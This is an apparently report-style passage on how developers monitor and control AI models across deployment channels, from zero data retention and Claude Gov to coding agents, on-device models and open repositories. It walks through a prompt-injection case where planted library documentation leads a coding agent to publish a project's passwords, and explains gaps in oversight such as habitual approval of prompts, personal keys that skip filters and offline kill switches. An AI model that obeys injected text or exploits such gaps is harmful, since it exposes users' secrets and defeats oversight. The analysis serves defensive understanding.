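Customers still have good reasons to want ZDR. A law firm holds privileged documents, a bank knows about deals before the market does, and a drug company handles safety reports. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many such businesses work under rules about who may see this information. If another company stores it, they may have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts. Some customers may have no right to let a host's employees read the material. Thieves can also steal stored prompts.

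Anthropic responded in September 2026 by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets the customer keep the 30 days of logs in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the logs for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer. The customer's staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the logs. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

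This should work well when the customer is the victim, for instance when a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials or an employee abuses the bank's account. It looks weaker when the customer's management is responsible, because the warning then goes to the people it is about. Anthropic also doesn't say in its announcement whether its systems can compare one customer's traffic with another's, which they would need to do to find an attacker who has spread the work among several companies' accounts.

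Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal applications. On Bedrock, this exception lasts until the end of 2026. Anthropic can withdraw the exception in response to misuse, but it is less likely to detect misuse without stored prompts.

### Installations that the developer can't see

In all of these arrangements, an outside company runs the model and can at least screen requests. A customer with enough money and a willing supplier can avoid this screening by having the model installed inside its own network. Armies and intelligence agencies use classified networks, which they keep apart from the public internet. The supplier can't connect to these networks remotely, so whatever it wants the model to do or refuse has to be in place at delivery.

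Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security users, illustrates how much control a developer keeps when customers use its models through partners' platforms. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov this way since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in commercial Claude and how they differ in Claude Gov.

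Anthropic shapes the behaviour of both the commercial version and Claude Gov through training, and the effects of that training remain in the weights wherever they run. The commercial version also has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Users also agree to follow a usage policy. For the Department's work, this policy is purely a contractual obligation, because Anthropic can't enforce it technically or directly see how the Department uses the model. If an official broke the rules, Anthropic would probably have to learn of it from the Department, a partner or the press.

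### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

Two clauses in that usage policy led to a conflict over how much control Anthropic had. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026 the government responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the systems they serve. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

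The government argued that Anthropic might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's original assessment relied on the idea that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after installation. Anthropic denied this in a court filing covered in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), saying that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model, and that the Pentagon could test models beforehand.

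In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, or updates to them, to the Department. Court evidence strongly indicates that it could not do so after delivery. The government dropped its backdoor claim, and the California court found in August that Anthropic undisputedly had no such access. Much of the technical description comes from Anthropic, but the government did not contest it, despite having strong reasons to.

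In September the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the designations by two votes to one, based on Anthropic's control over the model before delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates that changed it. The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The California court had struck down the other designation, made under a different statute, as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

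The courts reached opposite results, but they don't seem to disagree about the technology. Anthropic can decide how a new version behaves, and testing before deployment may not reveal everything about it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The Department would face the same problem with any supplier whose model it can't fully inspect, including the developer of an open-weight model. With open weights, however, it could retrain the model itself and wouldn't depend on the developer for updates.

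The litigation is ongoing. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

In practice, only the customer could switch Claude off. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it, and the Department began removing it from its systems. Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract or supply a new version, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to provide Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic promised to help with a smooth move to another supplier if the Department dropped it.

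Claude Gov is a closed model, but Anthropic knows less about how the Department uses it than an ordinary inference host can know about how its customers use an open-weight model. Although "closed" describes who may hold the weights, the ability to monitor or stop the model's use depends on whose machines it runs on and what the contract allows.

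## Code editors and coding agents

Many programmers use AI models inside a code editor, often one made by a company that did not train the model. Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, works with GitHub Copilot, an assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub that offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Cursor, an editor that SpaceX bought in August 2026, also offers models from several developers. A closed model's weights stay on servers, as they do on a cloud platform, but the editor's maker decides what text the model receives and what happens to its answer.

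Code editors increasingly include coding agents, which open and edit files, run commands and use the results to choose their next step. Simpler assistants suggest code for the programmer to accept or reject.

### One question by three routes

Suppose a programmer asks a code editor why the payment code fails its tests. The editor collects the relevant files and the error message, adds its own instructions, and sends everything to a model.

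The simplest arrangement for the programmer is for the editor's maker to supply the model. With GitHub Copilot, the request goes first to GitHub, which filters both requests and responses for harmful content. GitHub then sends the request to a host, which varies by model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were hosted by OpenAI and by GitHub on Microsoft's Azure cloud, while Claude was hosted by Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. The host's customer is GitHub, so the host may not know which programmer sent the request. GitHub also had zero data retention agreements with OpenAI and, for most features, with Anthropic, so neither would normally have kept the programmer's code.

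Claude Fable 5 was an exception. Anthropic kept the prompts and answers to run its misuse classifiers, so its monitoring rule for its most capable models applied even in another company's editor. Businesses also had to switch the model on before their staff could use it. Moonshot AI, by contrast, received no prompts from people who used its open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code in Copilot, because GitHub and Microsoft ran the model. GitHub warned that Kimi might be less aligned than Copilot's other models and applied its own filters to it.

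The programmer can also supply a personal API key ("bring your own key"). GitHub's *Bring your own language model key in VS Code now available* (2026) announced this option for Copilot's business customers in April, with it on by default. The editor then sends requests directly to the model's host, bypassing GitHub's servers and presumably the filters that run on them. The host bills the key's owner and can ban the owner's account for misuse. GitHub receives usage data only from versions of its software that report it.

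A company can instead enter its key in GitHub's central settings. Both arrangements are called "bring your own key", but with a central key the requests still go through GitHub, which can report usage in full. GitHub recommends the central key for most organisations, partly because employees never handle it.

A code editor can also call an open-weight model that runs on the programmer's own computer through a program such as Ollama, so no outside company needs to receive the code. According to VS Code's documentation, people can chat with such a model offline and without signing in to GitHub.

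A programmer who picks a local model to protect confidential code may still be sending that code out if Copilot's inline suggestions are left on. The local model handles chat and small background jobs, such as titling a conversation. Inline suggestions, which appear as the programmer types, still require a GitHub account. In July, GitHub used models on Azure for its business customers' suggestions and models at Fireworks AI, an inference host, for people on its free and student plans.

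Copilot also offers its own downloadable model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, for machines with at least 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. If the user lets Copilot choose the model, it can send one request to the local copy and the next to the cloud. A label on each answer shows where it came from.

| Arrangement | Who receives the code | Whose account the model's host sees | Who sees the effects of a command |
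|---|---|---|---|
| Editor maker supplies the model | The editor maker and the model's host | The editor maker's | The user; the others see what the editor sends back |
| Personal key, direct connection | The model's host | The user's | The user; the host sees what the editor sends back |
| Company key through GitHub | GitHub and the model's host | The company's | The user; the others see what the editor sends back |
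| Local model | Nobody outside the machine, unless the editor reports back | None | The user |
| Model developer's own agent, hosted by the developer | The developer | The user's | The user; the developer sees what the agent sends back |

The last row describes tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which connect users to the model's developer without another company in between. Anthropic could reconstruct the GTG-1002 campaign partly because it managed the accounts that sent the requests.

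### What the model's developer can't see

A person using a chat decides what to do with the model's text, but software in a code editor may act on it within a second. The model can't run anything itself. As VS Code's *Understand language models* explains, it writes a request to use a tool, such as a function that reads a file or runs a command. The editor carries out the request and sends the result back to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished.

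The loop gives the model's host a lot of information. A chat user might paste in one function, while an agent may send whole files, error logs and the output of every command. But the host sees only what the editor sends. If the model calls for the shop's tests to be run, and the test script also deletes a database but outputs only "all tests passed", neither the model nor its host receives any sign of the deletion. The host can also mistake a harmless command for a dangerous one. A command that erases a disk looks alarming in a log but does no harm if the editor ran it inside a disposable virtual machine.

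The editor maker also shapes how the model behaves. It writes the instructions that precede the programmer's question, chooses which tools the model can use and decides which actions need approval. One editor's instructions might require the model to ask before changing any file, while another's might have the same model keep working until the tests pass. A developer's safety tests with its own agent are therefore a limited guide to how the model will behave in someone else's agent.

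Some editors also choose the model. VS Code's automatic setting picks one for each request based on the task's difficulty and which models are available. Copilot Fusion, a related feature, chooses both the models and the workflow for a task. If such a system divides a job among several developers' models, each developer sees only part of the job, even though nobody is trying to avoid detection. GitHub could still see all the parts that pass through its servers, so much of the responsibility for detecting misuse falls to GitHub.

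### Controls on the programmer's machine

A model's host can refuse to answer a request, but it can't undo a command that has already run on a user's laptop. At that point, the relevant controls are in the editor.

The simplest safeguard is a permission prompt. The editor shows the command that the agent wants to run and waits for the programmer to approve it. This works as long as people read the prompts. But an agent may ask dozens of times in an afternoon, nearly always for something harmless, so people start clicking "yes" out of habit or turn on automatic approval. Even if programmers carefully read 95% of prompts, a hostile command shown to 1,000 programmers will run on about 50 machines. Careful readers can also miss a harmful command because the prompt doesn't show everything the command will do. For example, a command to run the tests looks fine even if the test script deletes a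 database.

A sandbox restricts what a command can reach, whether or not the programmer is paying attention. It might, for instance, confine the command to the project's folder and cut off the internet. To steal a password, a command has to read the file that contains it and send the contents somewhere, so a sandbox that blocks either step prevents the theft. But agents have legitimate reasons to go online, such as downloading a software library, and every exception gives a malicious command another way to send data out. A sandbox also can't stop an agent from writing bad code into the project, and the programmer may later run that code outside the sandbox.

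Employers can set policies for their staff. In Copilot, an administrator can decide whether Claude Fable 5 is available, block personal keys in IDEs and prevent the program that runs the downloadable model from starting. An organisation can also choose the default model for new conversations, but employees can switch to any other available model. GitHub describes the policy on personal keys as applying to IDEs, but Copilot's command-line program also accepts such keys. These policies are good at preventing careless use, but an employee could get around them by installing a different editor, unless the company also controls what people install.

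The model's developer runs none of these controls unless it also makes the agent. It can ask for them in its contract with the editor maker, but would struggle to check that they work on millions of laptops.

### Hostile text in a project

Coding agents read a great deal of text that their users didn't write, including software libraries, bug reports and web pages. A language model receives this material in the same stream of tokens as its instructions, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection attacks exploit this confusion.

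For example, a stranger could add a paragraph to a library's documentation that tells AI assistants to copy a project's settings into a public bug report. The programmer at the online shop asks an agent to update the library. The agent reads the documentation, treats the paragraph as part of its task and publishes the settings, which may include passwords. Most of a hosted API's safeguards are poorly suited to this attack. The programmer is an honest customer making a legitimate request, and the attacker doesn't need an account, so the host has nobody to ban. A classifier would have to detect that the agent is following instructions from the wrong source.

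Running the model locally may make the problem worse. Microsoft warns in VS Code's documentation that local models might lack the safety filters of Copilot's cloud models and be more susceptible to malicious instructions, especially if the user has turned on automatic approval. Programmers who run a local model to keep their code from outside companies also give up any protection those companies would have provided.

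How quickly users get a fix depends on which part was at fault. If the model follows injected text too readily, its developer can install a better version or a new classifier on its servers, and every user of the hosted model benefits at once. If the editor lets some commands run without approval, the editor maker has to release an update, and users remain exposed until they install it. A maker that relays requests through its own servers can force users to update by rejecting requests from old versions, but this doesn't work for people who connect directly with their own keys or run a local model.

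Local set-ups need the most effort from users because the parts come from different suppliers. VS Code doesn't install llama.cpp, the program that runs Copilot's downloadable model, so users have to fetch newer versions themselves. Microsoft has also deprecated VS Code's built-in connection to Ollama and tells people to install an extension from Ollama's team. It plans to remove the older chat mode, which lets people use their own models without signing in, in February 2027. The replacement supports such models only experimentally so far.

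### Anthropic and Windsurf

A developer that has little control over an editor can still stop supplying it. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the code editor Windsurf less than a week's notice that it was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of three Claude models. According to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought it, Windsurf could get some capacity from other hosts, but not enough to meet demand. It removed the three models for free users and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. People could still use Claude in Windsurf with their own API keys.

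Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of news that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also cited a shortage of computing power. Neither reason concerns safety. *AI Neutrality* (2026), an academic paper, points to Windsurf's competition with Anthropic's own Claude Code as a further incentive. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and by July 16 Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, which also suggests that Anthropic's decision depended on who the buyer was.

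### OpenAI and Cursor

The dispute over Cursor was larger, and its causes were less clear. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on August 14. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex and Copilot.

OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would cancel. It proposed to end access on November 12, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. This gave Cursor 76 days to prepare, compared with less than a week for Windsurf.

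OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), xAI did this by distilling OpenAI's models.

An editor maker is unusually well placed to do this because it handles a huge number of answers to real programming questions in its normal business. SpaceX was also training a model jointly with Cursor, as it had said in June. OpenAI's worry was therefore reasonable, although its notice didn't accuse Cursor itself of misusing anything.

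The cutoff would probably have been more an inconvenience than a disaster for Cursor. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, programmers could have used personal keys or gone through Azure or Amazon Bedrock. But *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that several of Cursor's most convenient features need models that Cursor itself supplies, which a personal key can't replace.

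OpenAI didn't cut Cursor off. On November 12, it extended access without setting a new cutoff date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of the month, and on December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). It also credited technical progress by the two teams (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). The companies have not explained that progress or published the financial terms. OpenAI seems to have carried out only one part of its August plan, withholding new models, since Astra came to the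 editor only with the new agreement.

### Commercial and safety motives

The market research company IDC (2026) interpreted the planned cutoff as a competitive move that would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI did stand to gain, but rivalry alone doesn't explain why it singled out Cursor, because in July it was also supplying Copilot, another Codex competitor. SpaceX's case differed because of the history of broken contracts and the long personal and legal feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

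Anthropic had refused to supply an editor that OpenAI was about to own, but after SpaceX bought Cursor, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, but it is an important supplier as well. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use SpaceX's data centres. Both developers seem to have judged each editor largely by their relationship with its owner.

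OpenAI also gave a safety reason, saying that advancing capabilities had brought "a new level of accountability" for making sure that people use Astra within its terms. But the cutoff would have been weak protection against dangerous use by individual programmers. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could have entered a personal key and continued in the same editor. OpenAI could then at least have checked and banned that person's own account, instead of seeing only Cursor's.

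Distillation fits OpenAI's decision better, but the commercial and safety motives are hard to separate there, since a copy of Astra would compete with OpenAI and lack its safeguards. The December agreement restricts how SpaceX uses outputs, which suggests that copying was a central concern. Outsiders can't tell how strong the protection is, because neither company has said whether the agreement bans training on outputs or how OpenAI would detect a breach. TechCrunch also suggested commercial reasons for the reversal, including OpenAI's wish to raise revenue before going public, but nobody has confirmed them.

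## Applications and models on devices

Any application on a phone or computer, like a code editor, can either send requests to a hosted model or run one whose weights are on the device. The user may not notice a difference, but the model's developer can monitor and block requests only if they leave the device.

### One button, two routes

Suppose two note-taking applications each have a "summarise" button, and a patient uses it on a letter from a hospital.

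The first application uses a hosted model. It sends the letter over the internet, usually to a server run by the application's maker. That server adds instructions and an API key, which someone could copy if it were stored in the application, and passes everything to the model's host. The host screens the request, runs the model and returns the summary by the same path. The application's maker can connect the request to the patient's account, while the host may know only which company sent it. The button doesn't work if the phone is offline.

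The second application passes the letter to a model on the phone. Often the operating system supplies one copy of the model that all applications share, but an application can also include its own weights. Software on the phone runs the model and any filters, then returns the summary. This works without an internet connection, and neither the application's maker nor the model's developer sees it happen.

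After a phone reconnects, a model's developer can learn about its offline use only if the software recorded it. Android applications can reach Google's on-device model through a toolkit called ML Kit. According to Google's *Terms & Privacy* (2025), ML Kit doesn't send prompts or answers to Google, but it does send measurements of performance and use, partly to detect abuse. From these, Google might be able to tell that an application makes an unusual number of requests, but not what the requests are about.

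A local model also doesn't guarantee that the letter stays on the phone, because the application has the text and could upload it. Microsoft advises developers not to log prompts or answers from its on-device model without the user's informed consent. It also suggests offering a cloud model, again with consent, for when the local one is too slow, so the same button can use the local model on one day and the cloud model on another.

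### Why phones get small models

A model normally needs all its weights in the device's working memory, because it uses them for every token. Even if developers compressed each weight to half a byte, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 200 gigabytes. A phone might have 12 gigabytes, which the operating system and other applications also use. A model with 3 billion weights would need 1.5 gigabytes at the same compression, plus some memory for the text it is processing.

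Phones have much more storage than working memory, but moving data between the two is slow. Apple's largest on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, keeps its 20 billion weights in storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. A small part of the model processes the prompt and selects groups of weights that suit the task. The phone loads these and combines them with others that are always active. Many server models make a new selection for every token, but Apple's model revises its selection only periodically, because loading new weights for every token would take too long.

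At half a byte per weight, the full model would fill 10 gigabytes of storage, but its active weights would take up at most 2 gigabytes of memory. Even so, it runs only on devices with Apple's most capable chips. Other supported devices use a 3-billion-weight model.

Personal computers can hold larger models. Heise's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) describes a Microsoft machine for software developers that has 128 gigabytes of memory and can reportedly run models with up to 120 billion weights. So the hardware people own limits the size of the models they can run, and that limit will rise as the hardware improves.

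### The main built-in models

Apple, Google and Microsoft each supply small language models with their operating systems or browsers and let other companies' applications use them. The table shows the main models as of 2026.

| Model | Number of weights | Safeguards | How updates arrive | Ways to remove or disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device models | 3 billion, or 20 billion on the most capable devices | Safety training and guardrails that can block content | With operating system updates | Apple reserves the right to disable any feature |
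| Gemini Nano on Android | Two sizes in the newest version, with roughly 2 and 4 billion weights in active use | Safety training and filters on prompts and answers | Through AICore, an Android service that Google manages | Google controls distribution through AICore |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | About 2 or 4 billion, depending on the computer | Safety training | Chrome checks when it starts | A user setting, an employer's policy, or Chrome itself when storage runs low |
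| Microsoft's Phi Silica on Windows | 3.3 billion at its 2024 launch | Filters that application developers can adjust | Through Windows Update | The user, on some PCs; an application's maker, for that application |

The figure for Phi Silica's size comes from VentureBeat. Microsoft also supplies models with its Edge browser. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reports that the newest of these, Aion-1.0-Instruct, is smaller than its predecessor and works on many more PCs. Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million Android devices by April 2026, according to Google (2026).

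### Safeguards without a connection

*An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024), written by two Google employees, describes three layers of protection on Android. First, Google trains Gemini Nano to respond safely. Second, when Google trains the model further for a particular application, it includes safety examples where relevant. Third, filters check both the prompt and the answer before the application receives anything.

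These filters run on the phone, so they work offline, but AICore keeps no record of a request after processing it. Someone can therefore try 500 versions of a forbidden question against the same filters, and no investigator can later see that the attempts came from one person. Google limits how many requests each application can make and allows them only while the application is open on screen. Error messages about battery use suggest that Google designed these limits mainly to keep phones running well, but the limits also make the model less useful for producing bulk spam.

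Phi Silica's filters cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft lets developers adjust the strictness for each category, but says the most severe content stays blocked at every setting. The filters don't cover cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, which are major concerns for the hosts of frontier models. This omission is probably reasonable, because a model of about 3 billion weights can offer much less expert help than a frontier model can. Microsoft acknowledges that jailbreaks may work against Phi Silica and that filters reduce this risk without eliminating it.

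Filters on devices also block some harmless content by mistake. In February 2026, Apple's *Foundation Models updates* announced guardrails that were less likely to do this. Apple can't read the prompts its phones have blocked, so it presumably has to find these errors through its own tests and complaints from developers.

### Rules for developers and app stores

Application makers must accept conditions to use these models. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) bars them from bypassing the safety features, extracting the weights, using the model in clinical practice or building it into applications likely to attract people under 18. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* holds them solely responsible for the safety of their applications. According to the copy in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, Apple's agreement requires application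 makers to follow its acceptable use rules and maintain "reasonable guardrails." Microsoft classes Phi Silica as a limited access feature, so application makers need authorisation or a token to use it.

The person typing the prompt usually hasn't signed any of these agreements. If someone uses a writing application to compose threats, Google can hold the application's maker responsible for poor safeguards, but the user has no model account for Google to close, and Google probably doesn't know about the threats.

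App stores give Apple and Google another way to enforce their rules. A store can reject an application, require changes to it or stop offering it, even if the application uses another company's hosted model that the store doesn't control. But a store has no power over a website that offers the same model, or over customers who reach it through an API. A company could therefore add a filter to its phone application to satisfy the store and leave its other channels unfiltered. Removing an application from the store also usually leaves installed copies in place. The host can still refuse requests from installed copies that use a hosted model, but copies that contain their own weights can keep working.

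### Copying weights from a device

A device has to read a model's weights to run it, so its owner may be able to copy them. The developer can encrypt the file, but the device then needs the key to decrypt it. Special hardware can protect the key and make copying harder, but the weights still have to be readable somewhere while the model runs.

Chrome stores its copy of Gemini Nano in a file of about 4 gigabytes called "weights.bin" (9to5Google, 2026). The file is easy to find, though using it outside Chrome may take more work. If someone got the model running elsewhere, it would still refuse what it was trained to refuse, unless retraining removed those refusals, but it would run without any filters that Google provides as separate software.

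Google would probably lose little if someone copied Gemini Nano 4, its newest version, because Google builds it on Gemma 4, an open-weight model, and people can already download something similar. Copying would do more harm to a company that has spent heavily on a specialised model and puts it inside an application, since a competitor can install the application and look for the model.

### Updates and remote disabling

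Fixing an on-device model takes longer than fixing a hosted one, because the new version has to reach each device. Suppose 10% of the devices that still have the old model receive the new one each week. After ten weeks, about 35% (0.9^10) would still have the old model. If there were 140 million devices to begin with, about 49 million would still have a model with a known problem.

The speed of an update depends on how the maker delivers it. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome looks for a new model each time it starts, downloads it in the background and switches over without a restart. Apple's on-device model changes when a person updates the operating system, so people who postpone the update also keep the old model. On Android, Google supports three generations of Gemini Nano on different phones, so a flaw in all three may need three fixes.

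The same prompt may produce different results after a model update, so Apple tells developers to retest their prompts with every new model. Chrome can delete its model when storage runs low, even while someone is using it, and websites then lose any feature that relies on it. If users delete the file themselves, Chrome may download it again unless they also turn off a setting.

Apple claims the broadest power to disable a model. In its usage terms, it reserves the right to suspend, remove or disable any part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, at any time and without notice. The terms don't explain how Apple would use this right on a model already on a phone. It could presumably send an update or an instruction to turn the feature off, but neither would reach a phone that stays offline.

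Microsoft recommends that each application have its own "kill switch", a setting that lets the application's maker quickly turn off features that use Phi Silica. The application might check a server when it opens to see whether those features are still allowed. The maker then has to decide whether they should work without a connection. If they do, anyone can avoid the switch by staying offline, but if they don't, users lose one of the main benefits of a local model.

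### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Some tasks need a larger model than a phone can run. For these, Apple uses Private Cloud Compute, servers it designed so that even its own staff can't read users' requests. Apple hosts these models, so it can replace or withdraw them centrally, but it gives up most of the monitoring that other hosts do.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a phone sends a request to a server. The phone first obtains a list of available servers. Each server must prove cryptographically which software it is running, and the phone checks this against a public log of approved versions. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it. The request goes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

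Apple also needs to know that the request comes from a genuine user, without learning which one. It uses a "blind signature", which works somewhat like signing a sealed envelope through carbon paper. Apple signs a single-use credential without seeing its contents. When a request later arrives with that credential, Apple can recognise its own signature but can't tell which device received the credential.

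The server decrypts the request, runs the model, sends back the encrypted answer and deletes the data. It has no general logging system or remote access tools, and the only measurements that can leave the machine are those Apple specifies in advance. An attacker who took over one server would see only a small share of requests and couldn't direct a particular person's requests to it, because the system that assigns servers receives no information identifying the user.

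Zero data retention offers a similar result, but customers usually have to trust the host to keep its promise. Apple publishes its server software so that outside researchers can look for ways it might leak data, and phones won't use servers running anything else. Users still have to trust the hardware and the phone's software, which also comes from Apple. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits considered the design far better than many existing ones, but pointed out that Apple couldn't keep its promise to retain nothing if it used the system to train models. Apple says it doesn't train its models on users' private data or interactions.

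As with zero data retention, a classifier could still block a dangerous request, but nobody could review the exchange afterwards. Apple could limit how many credentials each device receives, which would restrict heavy users without revealing what they asked. Its usage terms allow it to act on "patterns of use", but the patterns that exposed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would be very hard to find in this system.

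### Google's part in Siri

Apple has confirmed that it worked with Google on the models behind the new version of its assistant, Siri. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it used the technologies behind Google's Gemini models to build the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, which includes two models for devices and three for servers. Apple presents these as its own models, so it would be inaccurate to say that Siri simply sends questions to Gemini. Apple doesn't say whether it started from Gemini's weights, trained them on Gemini's answers or only used some of the same methods.

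Google also provides some of the machines. The most capable of the five models, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia processors in Google Cloud and handles complex reasoning and tasks that need tools. The other server models run on Apple's own chips. According to InfoQ (2026), the use of Google Cloud was still in preview in summer 2026, and Apple was still running its own servers.

Google shouldn't be able to monitor the requests its machines process. Apple says it has complete control over the software, and its devices won't send data to servers running software Apple hasn't approved. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of the Google hardware in the system. For components that could expose user data, it requires proof of the software from at least two independent suppliers. Google's usual practice of storing suspicious Gemini prompts would break Apple's rules.

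If the system works as Apple describes, neither Apple nor Google can read what people ask Siri. But Apple introduced the protections on Google Cloud gradually during the preview, so users didn't have all of them from the start.

### Privacy and misuse

The privacy gain is largest for text that people would hesitate to send to a company. A keyboard that suggests replies has to read private messages, and an application that summarises medical letters has to read diagnoses. With a local model, no host stores this material where thieves could steal it or an employee could browse it. An attacker can still hack a user's device, but would have to break into devices one at a time to get what a single breach of a host might expose.

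The drawback is that misuse becomes much harder to notice. Microsoft warns that bringing Phi Silica to more PCs makes harmful use more likely, and calls abuse monitoring essential. But it receives no prompts, and it discourages application makers from collecting them without consent. It suggests they count how often the filters block something. A sudden rise might indicate a problem with an application, but no one can tell from the count alone whether the filters blocked an attacker or a novelist writing a violent scene.

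For today's small models, this seems a good trade-off. They can help someone write a convincing scam message, but so can open-weight models of similar size, which a scammer can run without any of these filters. The added risk from a built-in model is therefore probably low, while everyone who uses it gains privacy.

The case is less clear for Private Cloud Compute, because its models aren't limited by a phone's memory. Apple already uses AFM 3 Cloud Pro for tasks that involve several steps and outside tools. If a future version could give serious help with a cyberattack, the lack of monitoring would matter much more.

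## Open repositories: downloads, copies and licences

People who download a model from an open repository have their own copy, which they can change, rename and pass on, whereas the small models built into phones and laptops still depend on their makers for updates. The main open repository, Hugging Face, hosted more than 2 million models in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

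### From upload to use

To publish a model on Hugging Face, a developer creates a page for it and uploads the weights and a "model card" that describes the model. The page also lists the licence. By default, anyone can download the files, and the developer sees little more than a running total of downloads.

The developer can also put a gate on the page, requiring visitors to log in and accept conditions or give their contact details. Some gates let everyone through automatically, so they record who asked for the weights but don't limit who can get them. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of ways to remove refusals from models, describes such a gate on some of the altered models from the research. Manual approval lets the developer turn people away, but it didn't keep the first LLaMA model from leaking.

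After downloading the files, someone may upload them to another site, known as a mirror, or publish a compressed copy that runs on cheaper machines. Others fine-tune the model or merge it with a related one and publish the result on its own page. An inference host may download the weights once and sell access to thousands of customers.

| Route to the user | What the developer can learn | What it usually can't learn |
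|---|---|---|
| Open download from the developer's page | The number of downloads | Who downloaded the model, and whether they ran it |
| Gated download | Also an account name and contact details | Whether the details are genuine, and what the person does with the model |
| Mirror or compressed copy | Whatever that page shows, if the developer finds it | Who uses the copy |
| Public derivative | Its name, and its origin if the uploader states it | How people use it |
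| Inference host | Whatever the host chooses to report | The customers and their requests |
| Private copy or derivative | Nothing | That it exists |

### What download counts measure

Download counts don't reliably measure how much a model is used. A company might download a model once and run it for 10,000 employees, while a test server that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year even if nobody uses it. Automatic downloads like these are common enough to distort the statistics. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads an old model called OPT-125M in its own tests.

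Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for this. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total. Old models still ranked implausibly high, so for many comparisons the team counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This removes a lot of automated traffic, but also real use of older models. The nightly test server would still add 365 downloads in a new model's first year.

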